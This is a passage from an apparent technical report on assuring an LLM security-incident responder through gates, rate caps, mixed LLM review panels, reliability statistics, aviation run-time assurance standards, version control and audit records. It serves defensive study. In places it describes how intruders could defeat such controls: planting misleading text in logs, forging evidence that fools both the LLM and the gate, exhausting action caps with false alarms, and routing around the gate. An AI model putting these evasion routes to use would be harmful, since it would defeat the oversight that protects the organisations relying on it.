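| Usernames and web requests in its logs | Nothing beyond the ability to connect |
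| Log files stored on it | Administrator rights on FIN-22 |
| Copies of its logs, sent at once to another server | Control of FIN-22 to add false entries, or of the other server to erase old ones |
| Traffic counts from the network switch | Control of the switch to hide traffic, but only a connection to add some |
| The payroll manager's answer by phone | A way to deceive or impersonate the manager |

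Suppose the responder decides that a large transfer from FIN-22 is a routine backup because the machine's log lists it as one. The switch shows 40 gigabytes going to an outside address, while real backups stay inside the company. An intruder on FIN-22 can fake a backup entry in the log but can't lower the switch's count. The team could therefore bar the responder from dismissing a serious alert based only on the suspect machine's records of its own activity.

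Some evidence is even harder to falsify. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) uses hardware to record the path a program takes through its code, and malicious software on the device can't alter the record. The record can show an unusual path, but not who caused it or why. Independent evidence does more than the other remedies here to prevent missed intrusions, but someone or something must still interpret it.

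### Caps that an intruder can use up

A cap on actions per hour works even when all the evidence is false, because the software only has to count the responder's actions. But the cap can't help with an intrusion the responder has missed.

An intruder can also exploit the cap. If the responder may isolate five machines an hour, an intruder who triggers five false alarms in the first ten minutes leaves it unable to isolate anything for the next fifty. The team could keep a separate allowance for its most important machines and call an analyst as soon as either allowance runs out. Koutidis and colleagues limit the number of actions in each batch and add a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again, so one machine that raises many alerts can't use up the whole allowance.

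MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots had corrected it, relying on the same bad reading each time. This suggests another limit on the responder, which is that it shouldn't keep repeating an action that people have reversed. If an analyst reconnects a server, the responder shouldn't isolate it again without approval or new evidence from a different source. The drawback is that an analyst who reconnects a compromised server by mistake gives the intruder more time.

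The cap also has to be kept where the intruder can't change it. The Binance thieves took about $6.3 billion in nearly four hours, or roughly $1.6 billion an hour. A limit of $100 million an hour would have held the loss to about $400 million, but only if thieves with access to the wallet systems couldn't raise it.

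## How much reliability a monitor allows one to claim

Before switching on an LLM responder, a manager will want to know how often it will do serious harm despite its gates, caps and fallbacks. Civil aviation has a numerical target for the same kind of risk, which is that a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets this target still has about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years, so the target isn't unreasonably strict. But no feasible amount of testing can show that a system meets it.

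### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that p is below the value for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require companies to use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered.

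To support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a test has to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Sharing the test among 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year cuts this to 1,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA made a similar calculation for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one.

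Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the trend doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs and found that just waiting for the last necessary fault to appear would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early and rare ones late, so each improvement takes longer than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

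Security teams don't need a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹, but they have far less evidence. A responder that handled 200 incidents without a mistake could still be getting up to 1.5 per cent of incidents wrong, and a single mistake would raise that bound to about 2.4 per cent. At 76 alerts a day, 1.5 per cent is more than one mistake a day. These bounds assume a random sample, but Barbieri and colleagues chose their 200 incidents for variety.

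Suppose a team handles 20 incidents a day and will accept one wrongly isolated server in ten years. By the rule of three, it needs 30 years' worth of incidents, about 219,000, without such a mistake. At 30 seconds each, one machine could replay them in eleven weeks. The obstacle is finding that many realistic incidents for which the team knows the right answer.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe the same shift in other industries. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so testing was now limited by how far anyone could trust the test equipment and its verdicts. If graders notice only half of a responder's mistakes, for example, a clean record supports a bound of 6/n, not 3/n. Littlewood and Strigini stand by their basic message of 1993 but deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit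 depends on the system and the evidence.

### Why an attacker spoils the sample

The rule of three works only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet and occur in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. An intruder makes the problem harder than a new environment does, because an intruder can change tactics in response to the system's actions.

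Suppose a responder passes 3,000 tests in which the logs contain misleading text, randomly reworded each time. The team can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one wording in 1,000 misleads the responder. But if one in 1,000 does, an attacker who tries 3,000 random wordings has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and a competent attacker will do better than trying wordings at random. The attacker can then reuse a successful wording until someone notices, which raises the responder's failure rate to close to 100 per cent, even though the team tested honestly and calculated correctly.

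Real incidents are not independent either. If one group uses the same trick against forty machines, the forty incidents give the team little more evidence than one would. Last year's incidents also reflect what worked against the defences in place then.

Paying people to attack the responder is still worthwhile because they find faults. A team can report that four testers spent two weeks trying to make the responder isolate a server and failed. But that describes the effort of those four people, and no formula turns it into a failure probability per incident.

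### A complex channel and a simple one

Engineers who can't test one system long enough to show the reliability they need may try combining two. If each fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, they fail together one time in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

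The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on half of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs. If their failures within the hard inputs are unrelated, both fail on the same input 0.25 per cent of the time, which is 100 times the 0.0025 per cent obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

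When software is very reliable, testing is unlikely to reveal that different versions tend to fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

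Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work began with the protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it might be free of faults.

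Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it will never break the critical safety requirement, however long it runs. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. B either has a flaw or it doesn't, and knowing which reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this occasion. So

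P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

This step is invalid when both channels are merely reliable, because a failure of one is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other more likely to fail too.

For an LLM responder, A is the LLM and B the gate. The system fails if a forbidden action runs, such as isolating a server without approval. If the LLM proposes one in 1 per cent of incidents, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the gate has a flaw, then

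0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or at most one failure in 100,000 incidents.

The figure of one in 100,000 incidents is an average over all companies, so it doesn't give the rate at any one of them. If 1,000 companies each have their own gate and one gate is flawed, a forbidden action may run in one of every 100 incidents at that company and will never run at the other 999. A team doesn't know which kind of gate it has.

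A simple gate protects against attackers in a way that testing the LLM does not. In the same example, suppose an intruder learns to make the LLM propose a forbidden action every time. The 0.01 becomes 1, and the bound rises to 0.001. But the intruder still can't get the action past the gate at the 999 companies whose gates have no flaw, because looking for a flaw doesn't create one. Independence may fail under attack, since an intruder who finds a flaw in the gate will then work on the LLM. Even then, the probability that the system fails can't exceed the probability that the gate is imperfect.

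The result has demanding conditions. Littlewood and Rushby think a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 is credible for a very simple channel that engineers have analysed thoroughly, preferably with a computer-checked mathematical proof. If final testing reveals even one failure, the engineers can no longer claim perfection and have to replace the whole channel. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

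The two channels must also have nothing in common that could defeat both. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term C:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 0.00001 for C in a well-designed protection system, which would double the bound in the example. For an LLM responder, C has to cover a forged log that misleads both the LLM and the gate, an administrator account that bypasses the gate, and a policy that its authors misunderstood. If their combined probability is 1 in 1,000, they account for 99 per cent of the bound, and further work on the gate's code would barely lower it.

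Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Littlewood and Rushby report a convenient rule for combining such uncertain claims, which is to multiply the claimed probabilities and add the doubts about each. A team that is 95 per cent confident in the 0.01 and 90 per cent confident in the 0.001 can be at least 85 per cent confident in their product.

### When the monitor intervenes needlessly

So far the gate can only help. But a gate can also block an action that should have run, and the LLM has no way to correct it. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat needless intervention as a separate failure with its own probability and cost. For a monitor like this one, leaving out faults in shared equipment, the expected cost per year is at most

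(cost of a missed failure × LLM failures per year × chance the gate can miss one) + (cost of a needless block × needless blocks per year from a flawed gate × chance the gate has that flaw)

Suppose the LLM proposes ten forbidden actions a year, each of which would cost £100,000, and the gate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting them through. The expected loss is £1,000 a year. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a flaw makes the gate block 50 good actions a year, at a cost of £5,000 each. The expected loss from these needless blocks is £2,500 a year, so the team should now focus on reducing them.

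On an aircraft, a needless intervention can be very dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had detected roll rates above 40 degrees per second. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor's designers had considered such rates physically implausible, so the monitor treated them as a sign of a faulty data connection. It reset the connection, which blanked the displays.

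Littlewood and Rushby suggest that when a needless intervention could do this much harm, the chance that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million. A chance of about one in 1,000 may be low enough if testing also shows that the monitor would rarely intervene needlessly even with such a flaw.

### Two language models checking each other

A simple gate can't judge whether an isolation is wise, so many designers use a second LLM for that. If each model is wrong 1 per cent of the time, designers can't simply multiply the two rates and claim that both are wrong only 0.01 per cent of the time. Neither model has any claim to perfection, so the calculation depends on their failures being independent, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment discredited.

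For two models that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have a correlation ρ,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means the failures are unrelated, and 1 means the models always fail together. With p at 0.01 and ρ at 0.3, both models fail 0.31 per cent of the time, 31 times as often as they would if their failures were unrelated. The second model then misses 31 per cent of the first one's mistakes instead of 1 per cent. Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint failure rate.

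He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested how much the choice of reviewers matters. In their system, an LLM agent proposing a change to a company's cloud infrastructure must submit the change, the conditions that must stay true afterwards, and its evidence. A panel of two, four or seven other LLM agents reviews the proposal, with more reviewers for riskier changes. The reviewers use different models, have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and have read-only access. Software weights their votes by past reliability, and some roles have a veto. A separate gate executes the change only after checking the signed votes.

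He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates and kept 400 for the test, of which 250 were safe, 120 unsafe and 30 ambiguous. They ran each safe or unsafe scenario five times.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One LLM checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

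The panel of copies stopped unsafe changes no better than one LLM reviewing its own work. It may not have been worse either, because the confidence intervals overlap and the panel used a small, fast model that may have been weaker. The mixed panel did far better. The median review took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

Giving the reviewers different roles mattered, as did using different models. When He and Yu gave the reviewers generic instructions instead, unsafe approvals rose from 0.3 to 14.8 per cent. A team that sends the same prompt to three different models may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

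He and Yu also simulated the panels at various levels of correlation, which allows a rough estimate of how correlated the real reviewers were. The panel of copies would have approved 4.9 per cent of unsafe changes with no correlation and 21.0 per cent with complete correlation. The real panel also approved 21.0 per cent, so the copies behaved like a single reviewer. The mixed panel would have approved 8.4 per cent with complete correlation. It actually approved 0.3 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.25. However, that figure is based on about two wrong approvals in 600 runs, and its confidence interval extends to 0.8 per cent, which is consistent with a correlation of 0.5.

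The 0.3 per cent is probably too optimistic for incident response. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 120 unsafe scenarios gives an upper bound of only 2.5 per cent, and five runs of the same scenario still count as one scenario. He and Yu tested their own system and tuned it on scenarios from the same templates as the test scenarios. The unsafe changes were mistakes such as deleting the only usable backup, which is easier to spot than a change an intruder has disguised as reasonable. The main results also leave out the ambiguous scenarios, in which important information was missing, as it nearly always is early in an incident.

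A mixed panel is still a sensible addition to a gate. It can catch bad proposals that no rule forbids, and it lowers the LLM's failure rate, which is the first number in Littlewood and Rushby's product. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, a second model cuts that rate from 1 per cent to 0.31 per cent. The panel can't replace the gate, because an attacker may be able to push the rate back up.

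### Perfect only with respect to the rule

The monitor on flight 903 worked as its designers had specified, but its rule wrongly treated a fast roll as proof of bad data. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a nearly perfect monitor if its rule is a poor guide to the danger. They also reject extending the claim of perfection to the rule, because a rule may fit one situation and not the next. How well the rule fits is therefore a question of reliability, which the team must assess by testing.

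This greatly narrows what the figure of one in 100,000 means. It applies to forbidden actions, such as isolating a server without approval, and not to harmful ones, such as isolating the wrong server with approval. Suppose the LLM proposes a harmful action in 1 per cent of incidents, and the rules forbid four-fifths of these. The gate lets through

0.008 × 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.002008

or about one harmful action in 500 incidents. Nearly all of it comes from the actions that no rule covers. Making a flaw in the gate ten times less likely would change the total by less than half of one per cent, while a new rule that covered half of the remaining harmful actions would nearly halve it.

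Another Airbus incident suggests where to look for better rules. In February 2005, two engines of an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault had kept a computer's correct commands from reaching the fuel pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, perhaps to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This check would have raised the alarm much earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

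They generally advise monitoring the conditions that keep the whole system safe rather than the detailed requirements of one component. For an LLM responder, this means monitoring whether at least two of the servers that check passwords stay reachable, which the company needs to keep working, rather than whether every isolation command has a valid hostname. Software can check this condition before each action, and the check would stop a harmful series of isolations even if each one had approval.

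### What an assurance case could claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) consider how to write one for flight software that learns. They warn that the usual evidence could be misleading, because developers could show that the code running a neural network meets the strictest software standard and still not know what the network has learned to do. Likewise, evidence that the software running an LLM is flawless would show only that the computer does the model's arithmetic correctly.

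Alexander and colleagues recommend arguing mainly from what the product does, with evidence about the development process in support. Littlewood and Strigini made the related point in 2011 that good development practice is evidence that software may contain no faults, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. Such evidence is useful for a gate, which might be free of faults, but it gives almost no indication of how often an LLM will be wrong.

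Alexander and colleagues outline an argument that the adaptive system is at least as safe as a conventional one. The adaptive system must behave much like the conventional system wherever that system is safe, and remain safe in some situations where the conventional one isn't. Its special behaviour for emergencies must also not add risk in normal operation. A security team could replay ordinary incidents through both its playbooks and the responder and compare the results, or let the playbooks handle those incidents. Incidents without a playbook are harder, because the team can compare the responder only with analysts' decisions.

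A team could support some claims much better than others:

| Claim about the responder | Best evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| It never runs an action outside the list | Proof or exhaustive analysis of the gate | A route around the gate |
| It never isolates more than five machines an hour | The same, for the counter | Someone with the rights to change the cap |
| It handles phished passwords as well as the playbook | Replaying past incidents through both | New kinds of phishing |
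| It wrongly isolates a machine in fewer than 1.5% of incidents | 200 representative incidents without such a mistake | An attacker, or a change in the incidents |
| It contains attacks that nobody has seen before | Exercises with invented attacks | An attack unlike the exercises |

The evidence is much stronger for claims about what the responder cannot do than for the claim that it works, which a manager would probably rather hear. An honest assurance case would state the two kinds of claim separately and give a probability only where the team can explain how it got the number.

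### Layers of assumptions and guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues propose a way to combine such claims into one number. They want three layers of checks, each with a contract under which the layer guarantees a stated property with a stated probability if its assumption holds. The guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next.

Their example is a care robot that an LLM directs to visit three rooms. The user layer checks that the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. The operational layer checks whether conditions are ones in which the robot may act, and cancels one visit because a medical procedure is under way in that room. The functional layer controls the robot's movements while it carries out the plan.

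If U, O and F stand for the three guarantees, then by the chain rule of probability

P(all hold) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O)

If each factor is 0.99, the result is 0.97. If a team knows only the separate probabilities of U, O and F, it can add them and subtract 2 to get a lower limit. Three probabilities of 0.99 give a lower limit of 0.97, and three of 0.9 give 0.7. Three of 0.6 give a negative number, which is not a useful limit.

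The three layers certify different things and all of them must hold, so multiplying their reliabilities gives a system less reliable than its weakest layer. To keep the total risk to one in 100,000, each layer could fail only about once in 300,000 times. Multiplication has the opposite effect in Littlewood and Rushby's result, where two channels back each other up and the system is more reliable than either.

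The operational layer is the most useful part for a security team. In Bensalem and colleagues' design, it sets how much freedom the agent gets in current conditions, including which tools it may use and how long it may act before the next check. A team could let its responder isolate laptops only while logs are arriving normally, the inventory is less than a day old and an analyst is on call. If any of these conditions failed, the responder would switch to read-only tools. The functional layer is harder to carry over because it's built for robots, whose motion follows equations that a company network lacks.

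The proposal is a sketch, and Bensalem and colleagues say that how to estimate the probabilities is still an open problem, since an agent's successive actions aren't independent trials. They also have no settled way to keep the guarantees valid as conditions drift, or to extend them to several agents working together. They focus mainly on safety, not security. An intruder on the network could cut P(U) from 0.99 on Monday to close to zero on Tuesday, and a total calculated with the chain rule from Monday's value would then be wrong.

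Rushby outlined an assume-guarantee argument for adaptive flight controllers that suggests a partial solution. The conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable as long as the adaptation stays small, and the adaptation stays small as long as the conventional part behaves well. Rushby also considered adding a monitor that forces the adaptation to stay small, so that the argument no longer has to assume it. A security team can do the same with some of its assumptions. For example, instead of predicting that an LLM responder under attack will rarely isolate many machines, the team can add a gate that refuses the sixth isolation in any hour. The gate's limit depends on only a few lines of code, so the team can try to prove that it holds.

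## Approval, change control and audit records

Someone has to accept the evidence that a gate works, even if that evidence is a proof. In civil aviation, a regulator does this before the system enters service, and the manufacturer has to return to the regulator when it makes a significant change. A security team usually has no regulator, so it has to decide for itself what to approve, what to recheck after an update and what records to keep.

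### The roles in ASTM F3269

In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a run-time assurance standard for drones whose software could not pass ordinary certification. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the 2021 second edition. The group includes engineers from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the FAA and Boeing. The standard divides the work among five roles, which have rough equivalents in security.

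| Role in F3269 | What it does | Equivalent for an LLM responder |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job, without the evidence certification normally needs | The LLM |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the trusted parts use it | Code that checks and labels logs and alerts |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and chooses a recovery | The gate's rules |
| Switch | Passes on the complex function's output or the recovery's | Code that runs or blocks each action |
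| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | A playbook, holding action or analyst |

The manufacturer must produce evidence that every part except the complex function works, at the assurance level (how strict the evidence has to be) that the complex function's job would otherwise require. If a mistake in that job could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and the recovery function need the strictest level. The architecture therefore reduces how much software needs strict evidence, but not how strict that evidence must be.

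The approval argument depends on a coverage rule. The manufacturer lists the conditions in which the complex function will operate, such as a range of speeds. Each condition must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the manufacturer has to add it or prohibit operation in that condition.

A security team can do the same on one sheet of paper. Suppose it lists 12 kinds of incident on three classes of machine, for 36 combinations. If it has a useful rule and a tested fallback for 25 of these, the LLM may act in those 25 and only advise in the other 11. Ordinary code or a person has to decide which combination an incident belongs to, because otherwise the LLM would be setting its own permissions.

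Nagarajan and colleagues also report that it is unsettled whether the complex function's output should go through the input manager before the monitor reads it. This matters even more for an LLM, because its output may contain text that an intruder wrote. That risk is another reason to check arguments as strictly as Koutidis and colleagues do.

### An air taxi certified twice on paper

In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study for NASA and the FAA, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) tested whether this approach saves work. They drew up two certification plans for eCRM-001, an imaginary electric air taxi based on an Uber design. One plan used standard methods for all the flight control software. The other put advanced automatic-landing software behind a monitor, and gave the landing software a low assurance level and the monitor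 and a simpler set of controls a high one.

They then counted the software activities that each plan required.

| Level of confidence required | Standard methods | Run-time assurance | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aeroplane | 880 | 848 | 3.6% |
| Higher | 1,024 | 983 | 4.0% |

The saving of 32 activities is tiny and may not reduce the total effort. The count treats every activity as equal, and Peterson and colleagues warn that defining the monitor's boundaries will take substantial effort, which they recommend measuring in a separate study. That effort could easily cancel out the saving.

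They expect the main benefit to come later, when the company updates the landing software. It can do so at the low assurance level and leave the monitor unchanged, which might cut the number of activities up to sevenfold. This figure is an estimate based on a hypothetical update.

The plan also relies on a highly trained pilot. When the monitor rejects the automatic landing, the simpler controls give the pilot much more to do. Peterson and colleagues expect air-taxi companies to move to less experienced pilots over time, and the landing software might then need certification as the main system. So the company can update the software freely only as long as its pilots can land without it. Similarly, a security team that relies on its analysts as the fallback can update its LLM freely only as long as they can respond to incidents without it.

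### What regulators accept so far

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned AI, though showing compliance will require new methods. Each new version of a learned AI system has to go through safety assurance. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic and a lower priority, and expected it to stay at an early stage for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore have no established route to approval for learning AI, although the FAA hasn't banned it.

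In its roadmap, the FAA also asks why run-time assurance shouldn't use the backup all the time if the backup can guarantee safety. Usually the backup does less. A pull-up keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground but doesn't complete its mission, and isolating every suspicious machine would stop some intruders along with much of the business. The FAA also asks how confident anyone can be in the backup's guarantee, which is harder to answer.

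The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover systems trained by supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will extend them to generative AI later. The first set therefore doesn't cover LLMs. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving in that direction.

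EASA (2026) says a separate draft concept paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results, and advanced automation that may run with no person present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. Including reinforcement learning doesn't by itself allow systems to learn in service, because developers can train a system this way and freeze it before approval.

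The industry standard on how to develop and assure airborne machine learning is late. Two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. When a draft went out for comment in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. Its companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

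Aviation therefore has no rules for learning in service that a security team could copy, but the team can adopt aviation's practice of freezing a version, approving it and treating the next version as new.

### What an update leaves intact

Supporters of run-time assurance say that engineers can change the primary controller without repeating the safety verification. Nagarajan and colleagues describe easier upgrades after approval as a goal of F3269. The FAA, however, wants safety assurance for every new version of a learned system. Both positions are right for an LLM responder because they concern different claims.

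Suppose a team has proved that a gate blocks the sixth isolation in any hour, whatever the sequence of requests. The proof doesn't depend on which LLM sends the requests, so it remains valid when the team replaces the LLM. A proof that the gate enforces an approval rule for servers, or a list of allowed actions that omits "delete backup", would also remain valid.

The proof must, however, cover every sequence. Suppose the old model always sent one request at a time, and the new one sends three at once. If the count for the hour is four and the gate checks all three requests before it updates the count, it lets all three through and the total reaches seven. The gate had depended on the old model sending one request at a time, and no one had noticed.

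A valid proof also says nothing about how good the LLM's choices are within the rules. In the earlier example, where the rules forbade four-fifths of harmful proposals and the gate had one chance in 1,000 of a flaw, about one incident in 500 ended in a harmful action. If an update raises the rate of harmful proposals from 1 to 3 per cent, the result is

0.024 × 0.001 + 0.006 = 0.006024

or about one in 166. The gate works exactly as before, and the harm has tripled.

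A model update can increase harm without raising the overall rate of bad proposals. If the rate stays at 1 per cent but the rules now forbid only half of the harmful proposals, about one incident in 200 ends badly. This can happen because a new model may make fewer crude mistakes, which rules catch easily, and more subtle ones. A better model can also reduce harm, so this is a reason to measure each update rather than refuse it.

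In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) likewise lists sensitivity to model updates as one way AI differs from conventional software. After each update to an LLM responder's model, the team has to recheck the part of the safety case that covers this sensitivity.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. No LLM was involved, but the incident shows that a small change to trusted security software can do more damage than most intruders do.

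CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. The faulty update was only a file of detection settings, which the company sent out by a faster route to keep up with new attacks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a settings template that defined 21 input fields when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because the tests and all earlier settings accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never read it. On 19 July, a new setting required a particular value in that field. The software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A validator had checked the file before release, but it was also designed for 21 inputs.

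CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to delete the file from each one by hand. It took about ten days to get roughly 99 per cent of the affected software back online.

Afterwards, the company added a check that the number of inputs matches and another that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. It tested more fields with specific values, began releasing settings in stages, gave customers more control over when they receive them, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

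Several kinds of change to an LLM responder, such as a one-sentence edit to its standing instructions, look as harmless as an edit to a settings file. The team should therefore choose the tests for each change by what it could affect, regardless of the type of file.

CrowdStrike's validator also shared a false assumption with the file it checked, which is the common cause that Littlewood and Rushby warn about. Four and a half months of successful updates were weak evidence because none of them used the faulty part.

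### Releasing a new version of the responder

The team first pins the version by giving one number to the combination of model, standing instructions, memory, thresholds, tools and gate rules. Any change to one of them creates a new number. If the provider offers only a name that always points to its latest model, the team can't pin the model, but it can run the same 50 stored incidents every morning and look for a sudden change in the answers.

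Next, the team replays past incidents through the old and new versions. Suppose the old version gets 8 of 200 wrong and the new one gets 11 wrong, having fixed two of the old mistakes and made five new ones. If the two versions were equally good, each of these seven differences would have an even chance of favouring either version, and five or more would favour the old one 23 per cent of the time. The replay therefore doesn't show that the new version is worse. The analysts should still read the five new mistakes, since one might be a decision to isolate a payroll server.

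Replaying a stored incident is reliable only up to the point where the old and new versions act differently. If the old version searched the logs and the new one immediately isolates the laptop, the stored incident can't show how the intruder would have responded to the isolation.

The new version can then run in parallel on live incidents, with no authority to act. At 20 incidents a day, it processes 300 in 15 days. By the rule of three, a fault that affects one incident in 100 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in that time, although an analyst still has to recognise it. The parallel run tests the new version on current attacks, which a replay can't do, but it doesn't show the effects of the new version's own actions. Intruders also have no reason yet to look for its weaknesses.

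After that, the team gives the new version authority in stages. Releasing CrowdStrike's update to 1 per cent of machines first would have exposed the fault within minutes, because it crashed machines at once. A responder's bad judgement may take much longer to notice. If the new version handles a tenth of the incidents, or two a day, it will take 150 days to handle 300. Few teams will wait that long, so a staged release is mainly useful for limiting the damage from undiscovered faults.

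The last requirement is a way to restore the previous version. The team needs the old model, the old instructions and a copy of the memory from before the change, because the new version may have written misleading notes since. The team should also practise the switch and check that it works when the responder has cut off part of the network. If the team can't go back because the provider has retired the old model, it should remove the responder's power to act until another version has passed the tests.

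The tests a team needs depend on what has changed:

| Change | Redo the proof of the gate? | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| New model | No, if the proof covers any sequence of requests | Replay, parallel run, stages |
| Edited instructions | No, on the same condition | Replay, short parallel run |
| New memory entries | No, on the same condition | Regular replay |
| New action on the permitted list | Yes | Replay, parallel run, test of the fallback |
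| New or edited gate rule | Yes | Replay to find needless blocks |

This process takes weeks, and attacks can spread in hours. For an urgent threat, the team can add a temporary rule that restricts the responder, or let analysts act by hand. Rushing out a change that gives the responder more freedom is much riskier. Progent's distinction between narrowing and widening a policy is a good guide to which changes may bypass the usual process.

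### What to record about each action

When a responder has isolated the wrong machine, the team needs to find out whether the evidence, the LLM, the gate or the approver was at fault. A record of the isolation command alone can't settle that. A useful record of one action might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Full text of one alert, 212 log lines and two memory entries, with the source of each |
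| Versions | Responder version 31, gate policy version 12 |
| Proposed action | Isolate host FIN-22 |
| Rule fired | "Server isolation needs approval"; action held at 02:09 |
| Approver | The duty manager, by name; approved at 02:14 after viewing the alert and the traffic count |
| Result | Network switch confirmed isolation at 02:15; analyst found no intruder and reconnected the server at 04:10 |

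The record should contain a copy of the evidence rather than a link to it, because logs expire and an intruder may alter them. It should also contain the LLM's exact output, since running the same model again may give a different answer. The team should keep the records where neither the responder nor an administrator of the affected machine can change them. It should also restrict who can read the records, because logs often contain personal data and sometimes passwords.

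Decisions to do nothing need records too. If the responder closes an alert as harmless and it turns out that an intruder caused it, investigators will want to see the record of that decision. Refused actions are also worth recording, because a sudden rise in refusals may be the first sign that a model has changed or that someone is manipulating it.

If an action ran without individual approval, the record should name the person who approved the rule that allowed it. The FAA's roadmap similarly places responsibility on the people who design and maintain AI, stating that AI may control some flight functions but "is not accountable for anything".

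### Why the LLM's explanation is not proof

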